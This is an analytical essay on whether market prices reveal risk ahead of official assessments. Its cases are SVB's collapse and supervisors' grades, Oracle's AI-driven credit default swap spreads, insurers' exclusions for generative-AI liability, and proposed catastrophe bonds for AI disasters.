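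The April result is more convincing than the March one. March 13 was the first trading day after SVB's failure, and the banks that Moody's chose relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which funded about 61% of their assets, against 45% at regional banks that were not downgraded. The panic would have hit them hardest even without the Moody's notice. The study adjusts for the fall in regional bank shares, but daily prices cannot fully separate the effect of the notice from that of the panic. Investors also had a reason besides inattention to ignore losses at other banks, because the Federal Reserve had just offered to lend against bonds at face value, which made those banks less likely to have to sell at a loss.

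In *Discussion*, a set of slides on this and a related study, Kovner (2025) asks whether β is the right measure. Investors might judge each bank's own risk correctly without bank shares moving together. Kovner also points out that share prices reflect expected outcomes more than the worst ones. If investors see a 2% chance that a run will wipe out a bank's shareholders, the share price should be only about 2% lower, which an outsider would hardly notice. The danger was also less obvious than it now looks. Kovner and two co-authors used payments data to identify 22 banks that suffered runs, and found it hard to tell them from other banks by uninsured deposits and bond losses alone.

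### Bets against the banks

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they have a strong motive to find hidden losses. But few singled out SVB. Short positions were about 5% of its traded shares on March 1, 2023, compared with an average of 4.65% across all stocks, according to figures that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite.

More traders were betting against the industry. American Banker's *Who saw it coming?* reported that short positions in the largest fund of regional bank shares had climbed for weeks and peaked on March 3 at about 78% of the fund's shares. Some of these traders may only have been protecting themselves against losses on bank shares they owned. But other investors were buying, and a week before the crash regional bank shares were up more than 8% for the year, so anyone watching the price would have seen optimism.

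### Deposit risk and bond losses in the prices of 2022

Choi and colleagues judge investors more favorably. They compared 224 banks' share returns, relative to the S&P 500, in the year to January 2023 with those in the weeks around the run. Banks whose shares did badly around the run had tended to do badly in the earlier period too, so investors had apparently seen some of the trouble coming.

Investors had seen the deposit risk better than the losses. In the earlier period, a bank whose uninsured share of deposits was 18 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) did about four points worse, allowing for other differences. Unrealized losses on held-to-maturity bonds had no detectable effect. But between February 1 and March 17, 2023, a bank with losses one standard deviation above average did almost five points worse. The losses mainly hurt banks that also had many uninsured deposits.

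Choi and colleagues think investors ignored the losses because they did not expect depositors to leave. That assumption would have been reasonable for most banks, but it was riskier for SVB, whose deposits had been falling for a year.

It is less clear that investors foresaw a run, even in part. Banks with many uninsured deposits could also expect lower profits, because their customers would demand higher interest or move their money elsewhere, and that alone would lower their share prices. The study also uses balance sheets from the end of 2022 to explain returns during that year, when investors did not yet have them.

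The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that investors worried about losses for four months, and an effect that brief could easily disappear in a full year's returns. They also counted losses on all of a bank's bonds, while Choi and colleagues counted only those on held-to-maturity bonds. Neither study shows that investors priced the combination that destroyed SVB.

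### What the supervisors' grades showed

Supervisors had a different blind spot. *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) uses the confidential grades that examiners gave American banks. Examiners give each bank an overall grade and separate grades for areas such as liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk.

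From the second quarter of 2022, examiners lowered the market-risk grade at about 16% of the banks most exposed to rising interest rates, compared with 8% of the least exposed. Before then, the figure had been about 6% for both groups. So examiners noticed the risk only after the Federal Reserve had started raising rates, when most banks had already disclosed large bond losses. Overall grades did not respond significantly.

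Examiners also treated similar losses differently depending on the accounting label. Losses on available-for-sale bonds led to more downgrades starting in spring 2022, but losses on held-to-maturity bonds did so only in the first quarter of 2023, around the time SVB failed. Gopalan and Granja found no sign that examiners marked banks down for relying on uninsured deposits, though some of their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Investors had at least partly priced in the risk from those deposits.

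Earlier downgrades might not have achieved much. Downgraded banks sold some long-dated bonds and held more cash, but Gopalan and Granja estimate that if examiners had acted two quarters sooner, banks' unrealized losses at the end of 2022 would have been only $9.44 billion smaller. That is about 1% of the main capital of the additional banks that examiners would have downgraded.

### Not knowing, not acting and not publishing

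Rosengren, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston until 2021, and Comati show that examiners gave SVB an overall grade of 2 ("satisfactory") every year from 2017 to 2021. The examiners gave its liquidity a 1, the best possible grade. Yet for about ten years SVB had relied on uninsured deposits more than almost any other regional bank, and by 2012 bonds already made up 55% of its assets.

Rosengren and Comati conclude that American supervisors tend to act when losses appear rather than when a bank takes the risk, and by then it may be too late to fix the problem cheaply. Shareholders made much the same mistake. SVB's shares did far better than other banks' in the years it was building up these risks.

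At least until 2022, examiners did not know how dangerous SVB's deposits were. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted in its own review that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as SVB grew. A warning from the market would have been most useful then, but shareholders were not worried either.

By August 2022 supervisors knew much more. They lowered the overall and management grades to 3 ("less than satisfactory"), but left the market-risk grade at 2 and cut liquidity only from 1 to 2. The Federal Reserve's review counted 31 open supervisory findings at SVB, far more than at other banks. By the December memo, clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. Supervisors still took no forceful action. They already had plenty of evidence, so a better market signal probably would not have changed their response.

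A newer review leaves unclear whether supervisors missed SVB's main weaknesses or knew about them and failed to act. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced its initial findings in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports the conclusion that supervisory staff "knew, or should have known" about these weaknesses. According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the findings reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence so far.

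Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports findings that a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors was to blame, rather than deregulation. Rosengren and Comati give deregulation more weight because they think SVB would have had to change if Congress and the Federal Reserve had not loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018 and 2019. But Choi and colleagues note that the official stress tests did not include a sharp rise in interest rates. They also cite an estimate that SVB would have met the main liquidity rule, which treats government-backed bonds as easy to turn into cash. Under the stricter rules, SVB might have passed both tests and looked even safer.

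Supervisors kept the August downgrade secret, so investors who were losing interest in bond losses that December did not know that examiners considered SVB's management unsatisfactory. Petrou (2024) argues that supervisors should publish their grades, because their fear of disrupting markets makes them wait too long to act.

Publishing supervisors' ratings would have had mixed effects at SVB. Until 2022, depositors would have read that the bank's liquidity was excellent. In August 2022, a published rating of 3 might have pushed SVB to raise capital while investors were still willing to supply it. It might also have started the run seven months earlier, since uninsured depositors took only a day to react to the bad news in March 2023.

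## The debt of companies building AI data centers: Oracle, 2025–2026

Oracle, long known for its database software, now also rents computing power to AI developers and has borrowed heavily to do so. By November 2025, traders were buying credit default swaps on Oracle's debt to bet against the AI boom or protect themselves against its end. On December 4, 2026, the yearly cost of insuring that debt for five years reached a record of about 385 basis points. S&P Global Ratings still rated Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating and one step above junk.

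### Why traders chose Oracle

Oracle has far more debt relative to its earnings than its main competitors. Ranganathan, in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, put its debt at $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The ratio was below 1 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Oracle had also signed about $260 billion of data-center leases that did not yet count as debt. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, it spent nearly $24 billion more cash than its business brought in. S&P expected that gap to reach $42 billion the following fiscal year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

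Whether Oracle can repay its debt depends largely on OpenAI, which accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle. CreditSights' *Oracle Client FAQs* (2026) describes a single five-year, $300 billion contract with OpenAI. At the start of 2026, OpenAI had more than $1 trillion of obligations and only about $20 billion of revenue, according to *Oracle defused 'the key risk going into 2026,' BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026).

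If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on its data centers. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts run for five at most. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own services, but Oracle has much less use for them.

OpenAI is hard to bet against directly because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but investors can bet on its finances indirectly through Oracle's CDS. Lenders also struggle to value OpenAI. 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为"信用风险"*, relays reports that this difficulty forced SoftBank, a Japanese investor, to shrink a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion.

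Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) called the contracts the market's preferred way to hedge against the AI boom or bet against it. Buyers expected the spread to rise if investors lost faith in AI, though few expected Oracle to default soon. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt in November 2025 pays about $111,000 a year. A new buyer in December 2026 would pay $385,000, so the first buyer could sell the contract at a large profit even if Oracle never missed a payment.

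### The spread beside the ratings

| Date | Five-year CDS spread (basis points) | Rating action or company statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | S&P (BBB) and Moody's (Baa2, the equivalent grade) change their outlooks to negative |
| October 13, 2025 | | Fitch confirms BBB with a stable outlook |
| November 19, 2025 | 111 | |
| December 2025 | 141 | One of Oracle's two chief executives says it is committed to an investment-grade rating |
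| February 1–2, 2026 | | Oracle announces a plan to raise $45–50 billion and sells $25 billion of bonds |
| March 27, 2026 | 198 | |
| July 9, 2026 | | S&P cuts its rating to BBB- with a stable outlook |
| July 20, 2026 | 203 | |
| By August 4, 2026 | 215 | |
| November 2, 2026 | | Moody's confirms Baa2 with a negative outlook |
| November 25, 2026 | 356 | |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 | S&P's rating is still BBB- |

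Bloomberg reported both spreads for 2025, the second in an article that Treasury & Risk republished. The March and July figures come from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* and 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现"恐慌迹象"？* (2026). The August figure comes from Ranganathan's article for Reuters, and the November 25 figure from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarizes a Reuters story, and 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) both give the record as 384.87. Some of these are closing prices and others are peaks during the day, so differences of a few basis points mean little.

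Whether the spread rose before the official assessment changed depends on whether a negative outlook, an agency's warning that it may cut a rating, counts as a change. S&P and Moody's both issued one in July 2025. The spread then roughly tripled by November, so the agencies' first warnings probably came before most of the rise.

The spread rose ahead of S&P's downgrade, reaching 198 basis points more than three months before the cut, and it was at almost exactly the same level eight days after. Traders had apparently already allowed for the bad news, much as CDS traders often had in the banking crisis. Between August and December 2026, the spread rose by another 170 basis points while Moody's confirmed its rating. That rise will look like an early warning if more downgrades follow, or a false alarm if Oracle stays investment grade and repays its debts.

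Oracle's assurances did not calm investors for long. Its February plan included only one bond sale for 2026, and analysts at Bank of America welcomed the clarity. The next day Oracle posted that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments." Its shares had been up about 2% that day but ended down about 2%. By November Oracle was preparing to sell another $10 billion of notes, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文"Baa2"高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), so investors who had doubted that one bond sale would be enough were right.

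### What a 27% chance of default means

The usual formula, with lenders recovering 40% of what they are owed, converts the December spread into a default probability:

3.85% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.4% a year

1 − e^(−0.064 × 5) ≈ 27% over five years

The same calculation gives about 9% for the spread of November 2025 and 16% for that of July 20, 2026.

The 27% is a risk-neutral probability, so it is probably too high as a forecast. Nobody can observe how much of the spread compensates sellers for bearing risk, but if it is half, the forecast drops to about 15%.

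The recovery rate is also a guess. The five-year probability of default is 21% if lenders would recover only 20% of what they are owed, and 38% if they would recover 60%. Lenders might recover a large share because Oracle's software business is large and profitable, and a bankruptcy court could keep it running or sell it. But Oracle leases many of its data centers, and a Moody's analyst told Reuters that the company therefore cannot sell them or pledge them to lenders.

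The 27% figure also doesn't measure the chance that the AI boom will end within five years. Oracle could survive a crash by selling shares and cutting its spending, or fail during a boom if OpenAI lost its customers to a competitor.

### Why the rating agencies moved more slowly

S&P is being patient with Oracle mainly because the company has to pay for data centers years before they earn much. Koharki (2026) quotes a call about the downgrade in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. On the call, S&P's analysts accepted that Oracle's finances did not currently meet investment-grade standards. They expected the AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years, and wanted to give the company time to prove it.

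S&P also viewed Oracle's financing plans favorably. Oracle had issued $5 billion of preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares, and it planned to sell another $20 billion of shares in 2026. Raising money from shareholders makes lenders safer, and S&P expected Oracle to raise more if its rating came under pressure. Oracle had also begun to ask customers to pay for some capacity in advance (PPC Land, 2026). S&P could cut the rating again if it expects debt to stay above 4.5 times EBITDA, stops believing that Oracle will generate cash by fiscal 2029, or becomes pessimistic about the AI industry (PPC Land, 2026).

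The margin for error is small. Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst responsible for Oracle, expected the debt ratio to peak at 4.4. S&P had forecast that Oracle would spend $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle then announced up to $95 billion. In the downgrade report, S&P admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required." Oracle's plan to sell shares would also now dilute existing shareholders more. The share price halved between June and early August 2026, so Oracle would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

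Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks S&P's forecasts contradict its rating. S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will rise 412% between 2022 and 2028, but that its interest costs will rise only 271%. For both to be true, the average interest rate on the debt would have to fall by more than a quarter while Oracle becomes a riskier borrower. Part of the gap may come from how S&P counts leases as debt. But Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% in December, so the interest forecast looks optimistic.

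The other two agencies had similar reasons. In July 2025, Moody's put Oracle's rating on negative outlook because of the cost of the expansion, though it accepted that the AI business could bring "dramatic growth and solid profitability" (*Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion*, 2025). In September, it flagged risks in Oracle's AI contracts but took no action (Reuters, *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts*, 2025). In October, Fitch expected the debt ratio to approach 3.5 and then fall (*Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments*, 2025).

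A downgrade can also weaken the borrower, which may make agencies cautious about downgrading, although none of them gave this as a reason. Some funds may own only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell Oracle's if it became junk. Oracle's interest rate on a $10 billion credit line depends on its rating, as does the financing of a $14 billion data-center campus in Michigan. Regulators also consider credit; weeks before the July downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-center operators, according to Milwaukee NNS.

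This resembles the trap that De Grauwe and Ji described for governments in the euro area, but higher interest alone would not quickly bankrupt Oracle. An extra percentage point of interest on $42 billion of borrowing costs $420 million a year, and Oracle's EBITDA is around $30 billion. The greater danger is that lenders could refuse to lend at any reasonable rate before the data centers start to pay for themselves.

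### How much of the spread comes from hedging

Oracle's CDS used to trade very little. In the seven weeks to November 14, 2025, about $5 billion of them traded, up from a little over $200 million in the same period of 2024, according to a Barclays analyst cited by Treasury & Risk. In the ten weeks to December 5, trading reached $9.2 billion, up from $410 million a year earlier, a volume at which one small buyer could no longer set the price.

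Large buyers might still move the price of Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS). Banks that had made construction loans for Oracle's data centers were buying CDS to insure against losses. Around 20 banks were providing a loan of roughly $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico that Oracle would rent. If the banks took equal shares, each lent about $900 million. A bank that wanted to insure half of its share would need $450 million of protection, about three days of all trading in Oracle's CDS at that autumn's pace. If all 20 did the same, they would need $9 billion, more than had traded in seven weeks.

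A bank that lends to Oracle may buy credit default swaps (CDS) on its debt even if it expects Oracle to repay, because it doesn't want to depend too much on one borrower. When many banks do this at once, they can push up the CDS spread even though nobody has learned anything new about Oracle. Investors who buy Oracle CDS to hedge a portfolio of AI shares can have the same effect.

Construction lenders who want insurance buy CDS and don't usually need to trade the bonds, so if hedging were the main cause of the high CDS spread, the spread on Oracle's bonds should be clearly lower. But the 2031 bonds, which mature at about the same time as a five-year CDS, yielded 8.47% on the day the CDS spread reached 385 basis points. Unless the five-year Treasury yield was above about 4.6%, the bond spread was higher than the CDS spread.

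The supply of bonds can also distort their yields. Oracle already had about $117 billion of bonds in the main index of American corporate bonds, and investors who expect many more may demand a higher yield simply because of the added supply. But prices in two markets with different buyers indicated similar risk, which suggests that much of the rise reflects real doubts about Oracle. A spread this high also suggests that lenders are not counting on a government rescue, so an implicit guarantee is probably not hiding much risk.

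### CoreWeave and SpaceX

*The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October 2026 that investors were buying CDS on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in its data centers, as well as on Oracle. CoreWeave's bonds were rated junk when it first sold them in 2025. A high CDS spread for CoreWeave is mostly consistent with those ratings, so it is less useful than Oracle's for finding risks that official assessments play down.

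SpaceX is a closer comparison because it also owns very large AI data centers and has an investment-grade rating. Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record Highs*, reported that the cost of insuring each company's debt reached a record in late November 2026. In July, S&P's analysts had described the two companies as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade."

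Oracle's and SpaceX's spreads set records in the same week, which suggests a shared cause. Both companies depend on strong demand for AI computing. SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic under a 180-day agreement that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a fall in demand could affect it much sooner than Oracle. But SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so its spread is a less direct measure of AI demand.

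The agencies' ratings of these companies also share an assumption. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and forecasts that all six will spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027. S&P generally assumes that in 2028 revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow down. If that assumption is wrong, the ratings of all six could be wrong at once, much as ratings of mortgage securities were when house prices fell everywhere. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are richer and could absorb the mistake far more easily than Oracle.

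### Which AI risk the spread reflects

An AI risk can affect Oracle's spread only if it changes how much money Oracle is likely to have for repaying its debts.

Recent movements in the spread fit this. On December 4, 2026, it rose by 21 basis points after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. On July 17, it rose by about 10 basis points after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a new model, Kimi K3. Investors worried that Kimi K3 would take business from OpenAI and other American developers, not that it was dangerous.

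Three scenarios show what the spread could and could not reveal.

In a weak-demand scenario, AI saves businesses less than they hoped, and OpenAI can pay only half of what it owes Oracle. Its $300 billion contract averages $60 billion a year, so Oracle would lose $30 billion a year in revenue, about as much as its EBITDA in fiscal 2026. Oracle would save some running costs but still owe rent on its data centers. The spread should rise sharply, and probably early, because lenders follow OpenAI's sales closely. But the rise would reflect the risk that Oracle can't repay its debt, not danger from AI systems. That danger might even fall, since developers would have less money to build more powerful systems, although a developer short of cash might also cut back on safety work.

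**A serious accident followed by regulation.** In this scenario, an AI agent shuts down part of a country's power grid, and governments restrict the most capable models. The spread should rise if the rules reduce demand for computing, and rise most if they hurt OpenAI. It could fall if the accident involved one of OpenAI's competitors and customers switched to OpenAI, or if governments limited new data centers, making existing ones more valuable.

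Before the accident, investors could learn very little about the risk from Oracle's spread. In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster added only 6 basis points to a developer's spread, and Oracle's spread rose by more than three times that on December 4 alone. After the accident, the spread would depend on how much revenue Oracle lost because of the new rules, regardless of how many people were hurt.

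**Dangerous but profitable AI.** In this scenario, OpenAI sells models that are extremely useful but also make it much easier to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. Customers pay OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, and Oracle repays its lenders. Oracle's CDS spread should fall, perhaps back toward the roughly 80 basis points at which its competitors' CDS traded in August 2026. Lenders might add a little to the spread for the chance of lawsuits or a ban, but higher revenue would easily outweigh that. They would also have no reason to charge for harm that came after Oracle repaid them. The spread would therefore fall as the danger grew, and rise only when lenders expected the harm to reduce Oracle's income.

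## Insurance: exclusions for AI and proposed catastrophe bonds

Liability insurance covers damage that a policyholder does to others, so it comes closer than bonds or shares to pricing external harm. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company's lenders may still be paid on time. But if a court holds the company responsible, its liability insurer has to compensate the customer, up to the policy's limit.

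Insurers can respond to risk by changing the premium, excluding a type of loss, lowering the coverage limit or refusing to quote. Outsiders rarely see what a large company pays for insurance, but many American insurers have to file their standard wording with state regulators, so exclusions are the easiest of these responses to observe. They are harder to interpret than premiums, because an exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't want a risk at the current premium, but not how likely it thinks a loss is.

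### The wording of the AI exclusions

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI," according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*. The biggest change came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions for generative AI available:

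| Form | Losses it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel and some copyright claims |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products sold and work completed |

All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", an association of insurance agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this definition lumps together systems that answer and then wait with agents that plan and act over long periods, though the two technologies have different risks.

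The exclusions apply to any loss "arising out of" generative AI, wording that requires only a loose connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, benefit-plan managers and professional mistakes. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI "by any person or entity," so it could apply even if the policyholder never used AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also excludes claims that a policyholder failed to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

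### How many insurers use them

By late 2026 many large insurers had obtained the right to exclude AI, but it was much less clear how often they did so. The best count comes from filings with state regulators, in which Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. A form filed in every state produces about 50 records, so the 4,078 records are equivalent to only about 80 forms filed nationwide.

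Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley among the insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. The "thousands" in the headline seem to be filings rather than policies.

Insurers don't use every form they file. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes filing as a way to have a form available for some customers or in case legal problems arise. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative-AI filings it covers. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional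 liability policies.

### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers have started selling explicit AI cover, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a stand-alone policy. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million for the stand-alone policies, which pay for failures such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement. They estimate that the largest corporate users will need 10 to 100 times as much. They call the products expensive and often narrow but give no premiums, and without those nobody outside the market can calculate the probability of loss that insurers assume.

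The new cover also leaves out AI developers, the companies whose risks matter most here. Testudo, a start-up that arranges AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' AI. Before its launch, it said it would not yet insure developers.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot get sufficient cover because insurers are "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them. The insurers' reluctance is a warning about those companies' legal bills, but it reveals little about what insurers think of the catastrophes that worry many experts, because the lawsuits concern far smaller harms.

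The largest companies can avoid outside insurers altogether. Google and Microsoft insure some of their own risks through subsidiaries known as captives. A premium that a company pays to its own subsidiary gives little independent evidence of its risk, because the same shareholders bear the gains and losses of both.

### Why insurers exclude AI

An insurer may exclude AI because it expects large losses. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found almost 11 times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. But a third of the cases were patent, copyright and privacy-related claims, which a general liability insurer could reasonably want to avoid without believing that AI is physically dangerous.

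Insurers worry more about losses that strike many clients at once than about the same losses spread over time. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole defective production run, so one fault leads to thousands of identical claims. Pools of mortgages pose much the same problem.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance this year of an AI accident that costs the insurer $1 million. Expected claims are $10 million. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer will almost never pay more than $25 million. If every client uses the same AI model and one flaw in it would cause all the accidents, there is a 1% chance that the insurer pays $1 billion. An insurer with $200 million of capital could easily cover the unrelated accidents, but it would have to refuse to cover the shared flaw or charge far more, even though the expected loss is the same.

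Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so shared failures are a realistic concern. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of those underlying models and cover the rest. If insurers did that, outsiders could tell that they were worried about shared failures, which is not possible from the blanket exclusions on file.

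Insurers also know less about the risks than their customers do. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, lists this gap among the main obstacles to covering generative AI, along with very large possible losses and high average losses. In its survey, companies that used AI heavily or had already had serious incidents tended to want insurance more. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones may therefore attract the careless ones, and it could exclude AI even if the average customer were quite safe.

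Unclear wording is a separate reason. After the attacks of September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, because insurance policies often limit the payout per event. AI could cause similar disputes. If one bad dataset leads a model to make the same mistake for 1,000 customers, a policy that pays up to $1 million per event might owe $1 million or far more, depending on whether the mistakes count as one event. Exclusions can also create new disputes. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

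About 40% of the generative-AI exclusions in the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's basic policy has reached its limit. Big "I" also reports about the same share for exclusions of every kind filed in early 2026. So insurers were treating AI much like the other risks they exclude, and the 40% share isn't a sign that they especially feared very large losses from AI.

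Lam offers a less alarming explanation for the exclusions. He argues that without them, insurers that couldn't judge a customer's AI risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. On this view, an exclusion means that the premium doesn't cover AI risk, and the insurer may have no firm opinion about how dangerous AI is.

Insurers may be too relaxed about AI risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed it adequately, while only a fifth of businesses in another reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think underwriters had spotted a danger others had missed.

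A better signal would be the price of removing the exclusion. If an insurer charged a company $100,000 a year for a policy that covers AI and $92,000 for the same policy with AI excluded, the market price of insuring that company's AI liability would be $8,000 a year. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to try to buy back the cover they have lost. If insurers reported those prices to regulators, and regulators published the averages, outsiders could track how the averages changed.

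### Earlier exclusions and their record

In the late 1990s insurers excluded losses from the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The date passed with only minor failures, but companies and governments had spent huge sums on repairs beforehand. Nobody knows how much would have failed without them, so counting the exclusions as a false alarm would be too simple. The exclusions also gave no early warning, because governments were publicly warning of the same problem.

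Insurers' exclusions for terrorism lagged the danger. Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra, although terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. After the 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they restricted cover or stopped selling it, according to Trout. Bank loans often require insurance, and major construction projects and commercial flights stopped for lack of it.

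Insurers resumed covering terrorism after the federal government agreed to share the largest losses. That agreement did not make an attack less likely, so their earlier exclusions must have depended heavily on how much they could afford to lose at once. A sudden wave of AI exclusions could likewise reflect insurers' lack of capital more than new evidence about AI.

Insurers were also slow to account for cyberattacks. Standard policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never considered, until the industry added exclusions and began to sell separate cyber policies. Trout and colleagues write that insurers often learned only from "bitter experience" to exclude catastrophic cyber losses, such as those from attacks by foreign states. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide. Insurers eventually learned what to charge by selling separate policies, and cyber insurance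 is now profitable.

AI may take longer to follow that path. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, businesses could already buy cyber insurance elsewhere. In August 2026, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product replaced the AI cover businesses were losing. An admitted product is sold by an insurer that a state has licensed, usually with approved terms.

The best case for relying on insurers' estimates comes from nuclear accidents, a risk that they agreed to cover. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time gave a figure of once in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years.

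Trout judges the insurers' figure correct to within an order of magnitude and the government's badly wrong. "Serious incident" is loosely defined, so the two estimates may not cover exactly the same events. But if the government's figure had been right, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 would have been extremely unlikely. In this case a price reflected the risk before the official assessment did, probably because insurers knew they had money at stake. Trout works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, and so has an interest in showing that they do this well, but the nuclear example is strong.

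The AI exclusions are more like the cyber case. Insurers began filing them after lawsuits had been multiplying for several years, so they lagged public knowledge of everyday harms. They can't yet be tested as a signal of catastrophic risk because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

### What a catastrophe bond's yield would reveal

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose putting a price on AI disasters by having AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, as insurers already do for earthquakes and hurricanes. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly premium. If a disaster met the bond's definition, known as the trigger, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which the entity would use to pay for the damage.

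The premium would depend on how much investors expected to lose and how much extra they wanted for taking the risk:

premium = expected yearly loss × (1 + risk multiple)

expected yearly loss = yearly probability of the trigger × share of the money lost

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a premium of 10–14%. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and higher for new or poorly understood risks. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350–500 million. That would cover very little of the losses from a catastrophe, but even a small bond could produce a useful price.

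An outsider would work backwards from the premium to the probability. Suppose a bond pays 12% a year more than a safe investment. The answer depends on the reward investors demand and on how much of their money they would lose:

| Assumed reward for risk | Probability if investors lose everything | Probability if they lose half |
|---|---|---|
| None (the risk-neutral probability) | 12% | 24% |
| Same as for earthquake bonds, 2006–2012 | 5.8% | 11.7% |
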